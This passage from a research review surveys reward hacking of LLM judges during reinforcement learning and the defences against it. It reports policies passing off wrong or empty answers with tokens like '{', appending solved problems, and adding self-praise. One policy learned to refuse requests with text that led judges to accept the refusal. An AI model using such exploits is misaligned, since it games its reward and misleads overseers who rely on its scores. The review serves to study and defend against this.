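Exposure concerns the first exploit, and others may follow. In four of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that took hold first had the lower FPR. In three of those four, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and had displaced the first by the end of training. Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so only responses the judge accepts more often can still gain. In a long training run, a rare pattern with a very high FPR remains dangerous as long as the policy keeps producing it.

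The experiments also don't show how often a policy learns to exploit patterns that weren't planted. Without planting, every pattern's exposure would have started below 0.03, some 70 times lower than for any pattern exploited first. Yet the policy in Huang and colleagues' runs found "{" and gibberish by itself. That policy was larger, at 7B, and each step had 8,192 responses instead of 256, which makes a rare pattern more likely to appear. Lyu and colleagues tested one 1.5B policy on mathematics with integer answers, and they looked only for known types of exploit.

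Comparing training runs is harder than comparing patterns within one run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with loopholes in the tests, using Qwen3 models with 0.6B and 4B parameters. Policies that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their responses were cheating. Even with the same starting policy, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem moved that point. It came earlier with more responses per problem and when the problems went from easy to hard. The runs involved no judge, but they probably mean that exposure can rank one judge's flaws under a fixed training recipe, while the timing of the first exploit also depends on the recipe.

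### Exploits that look like ordinary answers

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether a solution is correct, and a policy can exploit it without using strange symbols. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters on grade-school arithmetic, in 12 pairings with judges that saw only the problem and the solution. The policies exploited the judges with fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the solution.

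The damage varied greatly between judges. With OLMo-2-1B as the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 2% over 150 steps, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy ended where it began and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%. Flat accuracy is weak evidence of hacking here, because the smaller policy did not improve detectably even when Wang rewarded it for correct answers. The larger policy gained about 5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but none of its gains under the judges was clearly distinguishable from chance.

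Exposure may explain why these exploits arose without anyone planting them. About 78% of the smaller policy's training responses were wrong at the start, and the judges already accepted 16% to 45% of its wrong answers. Plausible mistakes were therefore common and often rewarded from the first step.

Wang's results fit better with the idea that how deep the hacking goes depends mainly on the judge's own accuracy than with the theory that hacking depends on the gap in ability between the policy and the judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were hacked less deeply (a rank correlation of −0.69), and in two planned comparisons, the pairing with the larger gap in the judge's favour was hacked sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the matter, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy.

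The exploit a policy learns also depends on how the reward is designed. In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), the judge was a fine-tuned 14B model that checked each step of a solution, and the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without checks on the format, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. When part of the reward was the fraction of steps marked correct, the policy split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the formula divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

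### Open-ended tasks

Reward hacking is difficult to see in tasks such as essay writing or medical advice, where there is no correct answer to check against. To study it, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created an environment called CHERRL and built a known bias into its reward. One judge scores a response against a rubric, and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. If the feature is present, the reward rises by 0.5. Because the first score is recorded separately, the researchers can see when the policy begins to favor the bonus over quality. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B.

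The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. These results were compared with how the feature related to quality in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The measure was an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses than in bad ones and below 1 if it is less common.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
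|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. A plausible reason is that ordinary training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, so these features spread even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise initially came with worse answers, so training for quality held it back. Six runs cannot prove this explanation, but if it is right, policies would exploit verbosity bias early, since longer answers are often more complete. In the two settings without hacking, the researchers believe the features were rare in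 those tasks, which fits the role of propensity.

Exploitation that began late could still do substantial damage. On medical questions, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on the HealthBench benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before training.

A judge that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges output a score from 0 to 9 directly, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. Every policy trained with a direct-scoring judge ended up with high scores from that judge and falling scores from the gold judge. Using larger judges, up to 14B parameters, only delayed this.

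The policies trained with reasoning judges scored higher and higher with the gold judge too, which is the usual sign of success, but the one based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to decline the user's request and add text that led judges to treat the refusal as correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where this 8B policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it.

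The effect depended on how the judges had learned to reason. They had first been trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, the policies again fooled only their own judge. Policies trained against judges with shorter chains of reasoning also did less well with the gold judge. The imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its skill, so that an exploit for one worked on both. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that other models share some of these weaknesses. Policies based on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the result partly reflects the starting model. Still, agreement between a training judge and a gold judge is weak evidence of quality when one has learned from the other.

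A rubric can fail even though it makes the judge check specific criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways this happens. In the first, the judge misapplies the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and examined the criteria the judge newly credited at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these credits that three frontier models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In the rejected cases, the response typically met only part of a criterion or merely touched on its topic. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

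The second failure remains even when the judge applies the rubric well. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the same three frontier models compared the trained policy's responses with those of the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The policy had learned to include more, which the rubrics mostly rewarded. About 90% of their weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for making true claims or avoiding something undesirable.

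## Which defences work, and how well?

The most direct defence is to train the judge to reject the responses that fool it, as in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 graded examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response from Qwen2.5-7B, and a YES or NO from Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. Typically, this sentence only introduces the first step, such as finding the sets A and B. It contains no answer, so they labelled it NO. They checked that none of these sentences matched the ten master keys, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000 examples to produce judges they call Master-RMs.

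The 7B Master-RM had an average FPR of 0.1% on the ten keys, and the 32B version 0.8%. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, which had already brought the 7B model's average down to 1.1%. The added sentences had a larger effect on the worst case, reducing the highest rate for any key on any benchmark from 11.5% to 2.9%. The 11.5% was for a blank space, which Master-RM accepted only 0.1% of the time on the same benchmark, although the added examples were all full sentences.

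A judge can also lower its FPR by outputting NO more often, but Master-RM does not seem to do this. On 500 human-graded answers, the 7B version reached a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 for the version without the added sentences. On VerifyBench, a human-annotated test of judges that have a reference answer, its accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 89.1% and 95.0% for the same two models. On the harder version of that test, it scored 84.4%, compared with 80.2% and 82.5%.

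### A wider search for exploits

Ten keys are a small test. In a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Li and colleagues present an automated audit called AdvJudge-Zero. It uses a model's own next-token predictions to generate likely response openings of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change the model's verdict from No to Yes. The strings are natural enough that a policy might produce them in training.

The researchers ran this search on six general-purpose models and tried the resulting strings on Master-RM. When a string replaced the whole answer, at least one string in the pool fooled Master-RM on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the benchmark. When they appended the strings to a wrong answer, none fooled it on any of 200 problems. Omni-Judge, an 8B mathematics judge based on Llama 3, had a failure rate of 58.1% in the appended test.

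These results probably understate how often strings tailored to Master-RM would fool it. For example, the borrowed strings fooled General-Verifier on less than 4% of problems, but ten strings that the researchers wrote to imitate its prompt layout fooled it on 32% of MATH problems.

### Variety in the training examples

Li and colleagues also used their strings to harden judges by fine-tuning them to reject known exploits. They trained Omni-Judge on 265 strings found on Llama models and tested it on 572 strings found on other model families. The table gives the share of problems on which at least one unseen string worked.

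| Strings used to harden Omni-Judge | FPR on unseen strings |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| All 265, sampled without balancing | 32.3% |
| All 265, balanced across nine classes | 10.0% |
| The 10 that worked on the most problems | 98.2% |
| 10 varied strings | 4.0% |
| 20 varied strings | 12.5% |
| 50 varied strings | 99.9% |
| The 10 original master keys | 15.0% |

The nine classes group strings by form, such as short fragments like "##", pieces of chat formatting, and imitations of the heading above the reference answer. Two classes contain 230 of the 265 strings, and five have at most two strings each. Without balancing, the rare classes seldom appear in the judge's training. On one benchmark, imitations of the reference heading caused 99% of the remaining failures. Balancing makes every class appear equally often, and it still helped against 3,954 new strings that the researchers found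 by repeating the search. Those strings fooled the unbalanced judge on 31% of problems and the balanced one on 12.3%.

The results for 10, 20 and 50 strings are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute the failure at 50 to a lack of variety, because 41 of the 50 strings came from two classes. But the full set was just as lopsided, and training on it without balancing gave an FPR of 32.3%, compared with 99.9% for the 50 strings. Each small set had only one fine-tuning run, so training instability may explain part of the swing. Variety also made no difference for two judges based on Qwen models. For Qwen3-30B, hardening reduced the FPR on unseen strings from 98.3% to 0.4% without balancing and 0.6% with it. The unbalanced version still had an FPR of 10.3% on strings from the second search, so even successful hardening left some vulnerability.

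### Hardening in a training run

To test whether hardening the judge protects a training run, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the ordinary Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with a hardened version. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of the 8,000 produced. Five of the ten runs with the ordinary judge collapsed, and none with the hardened judge did. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs inflate the ordinary judge's mean, but the median also fell, from 168 to 40. On GSM8K, hardening cut the number of collapsed runs from three to zero.

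Most of the false positives with the ordinary judge were empty responses. Across both datasets, it accepted 11,594 of them, while the hardened judge accepted 74. Even with the hardened judge, the policy degraded in two of the ten MATH runs, where responses shrank to fewer than 30 words on average.

The hardened judge came from the unbalanced recipe, so these runs do not test the value of variety. A similar experiment with Omni-Judge could not test it either, because the policy never found that judge's weaknesses, even without hardening. The policy was also very small. Three runs with a 7B policy and the ordinary judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. There were no 7B runs with a hardened judge for comparison. The counts depend on a crude check that marks a response correct if the reference answer appears in it or the numbers match.

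Static audits can miss weaknesses that appear when a judge is used in training. General-Verifier had looked nearly immune to the borrowed strings, but all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed, with about half of the responses counted as false positives. The policy produced truncated solutions with no answer, and the judge supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it, much as the 1.5B judge had done with "{".

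### Reasoning, voting and cleaning the input

Retraining is not always possible, so several defences change only how the judge is used. One is to remove the question from the prompt, but the effect varies with the judge and the prompt. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* also tests majority voting over five verdicts, with the judge using chain-of-thought reasoning before each one. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

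The effect varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. For the 72B judge, the error rate on the general-knowledge benchmark fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, but on GSM8K it rose from 87.6% to 95.5%. The 7B judge's error rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. With the Llama 3 judges, the method reduced errors on most benchmarks, but the 70B model also got worse on GSM8K.

Majority voting reduces errors that a judge makes less than half the time, but it increases errors that the judge makes more often than that. If each of five independent verdicts accepts an empty answer with probability 0.3, the majority accepts it 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so we cannot tell how much of the harm came from each.

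Another defence is to clean the response by removing special tokens and tidying the spacing before the judge reads it. When Li and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-30B, the share of problems with a successful exploit went from 96% to 97%. Cleaning leaves ordinary words in place, and these also fool that judge. A response of just "Okay" passed on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Cleaning might help more with Omni-Judge, whose weaknesses mostly involve chat formatting, but the researchers did not test it there.

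### Combining rules with a judge

Programs that compare answers by fixed rules are almost impossible to fool with a colon. In tests by Huang and colleagues, over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But they also rejected about 14% of correct answers in mathematics, and one popular program rejected more than half of those in general science, so the researchers had a judge recheck the rejected answers. A policy trained with this hybrid, using an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge, averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

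However, the hybrid does not protect the judge, because an answer like "{" fails the rules and then goes to the judge, which can still accept it. The run that collapsed after about 450 iterations used this arrangement. To block exploits, a rule would have to overrule the judge, for example by rejecting any response without a final answer. It would also have to cover more than one known exploit, since blocking a single pattern barely delayed hacking in some of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

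Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules miss few correct answers, and a hybrid of rules and a judge elsewhere. They prefer a discriminative verifier as the judge, partly because xVerify was not exploited during its training run.

### Changing the rubric during training

Rules are little help with essays or medical advice, where a policy can learn a template that satisfies a general criterion such as "well-organized" on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) weakens the incentive to do this by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The method scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

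The reasoning behind it is similar to that for diversifying investments. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k and δ_k the difference between a response's result on it and the group's average. The response's advantage, before scaling, is u = Σ w_k δ_k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, the advantage has

mean (1 − f)u and variance f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k².

Suppose one response gains an advantage of 4 on a single criterion, and another gains 1 on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, the mean advantage is 2 for both, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a noisier reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

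They trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and scored them on two separate benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The table gives the average gold scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
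| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the late score in these runs and raised it by at most 7 points, but it slows hacking rather than stopping it. On ResearchQA, the 8B policy's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping early would have helped more, since the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak requires a gold judge during training, while dropout requires nothing extra.

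The results also depend on how many criteria are dropped, and which ones. Dropping 60% of the criteria on the medical task gave a slightly lower score than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria make dropping less effective, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after the other is dropped. A version that drops similar criteria together did better at every policy size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

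Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad response that meets every criterion and another to revise the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. Repairing the rubric addresses gaps that a more accurate judge would not fix.

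### Detecting hacking during training

Since none of these defences is complete, developers also need to notice when a policy starts to exploit the judge. Response length is the easiest signal to monitor. In one of Li and colleagues' MATH runs, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 steps, but its responses then shortened quickly and were empty by step 170. On GSM8K, the three collapsed runs ended with average lengths of 0, 34 and 40 words, while the other seven runs with the ordinary judge ended between 69 and 242.

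A sudden change in response length, in either direction, is a reason to read some of the responses. A fall does not prove that the judge is being fooled. One GSM8K run with the hardened judge ended in empty responses, although the judge had accepted only 68 wrong answers in total. Some exploits make responses longer. On the science rubrics, the 8B policy trained without dropout reached the length limit in every response late in training.

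A second judge gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues used one that costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, which is affordable because it grades the policy only every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores for the 8B policy rose until about step 240. The second judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. This divergence is more informative than the size of the gap, because a constant difference in leniency could explain a gap but cannot make one score fall while the other rises.

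A second judge used to detect reward hacking can also be fooled. GPT-4o exposed the hacking in Huang and colleagues' runs, but it is also vulnerable to master keys. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one policy learned to refuse requests while its score from the gold judge kept rising, so comparing the two judges' scores would not have revealed the problem. A second judge is most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the first.

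An AI agent can also search the training logs for signs of hacking. Wang and colleagues built one and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had learned to exploit a planted bias. The agent saw the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses, guessed which feature the policy was exploiting, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread.

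The best version found hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from one run in which the exploit spread slowly. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found hacking in every run, but its total error ranged from 198 to 420 steps depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single response with some self-praise can look normal, and the problem becomes visible only when the policy adds self-praise everywhere.

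All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted bias. The agent needs some exploited responses to compare with earlier ones, so it can limit the damage but cannot prevent the first exploit.

One defence is to detect reward hacking and lower the reward for suspicious responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a classifier to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal activations, while a second model learned to evade it. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, using the classifier to lower rewards cut the rate of cheating on coding tests from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the policy also solved slightly more problems. The reward models in these experiments returned only a number, so it is unclear whether the method works with judges that write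 their verdicts.
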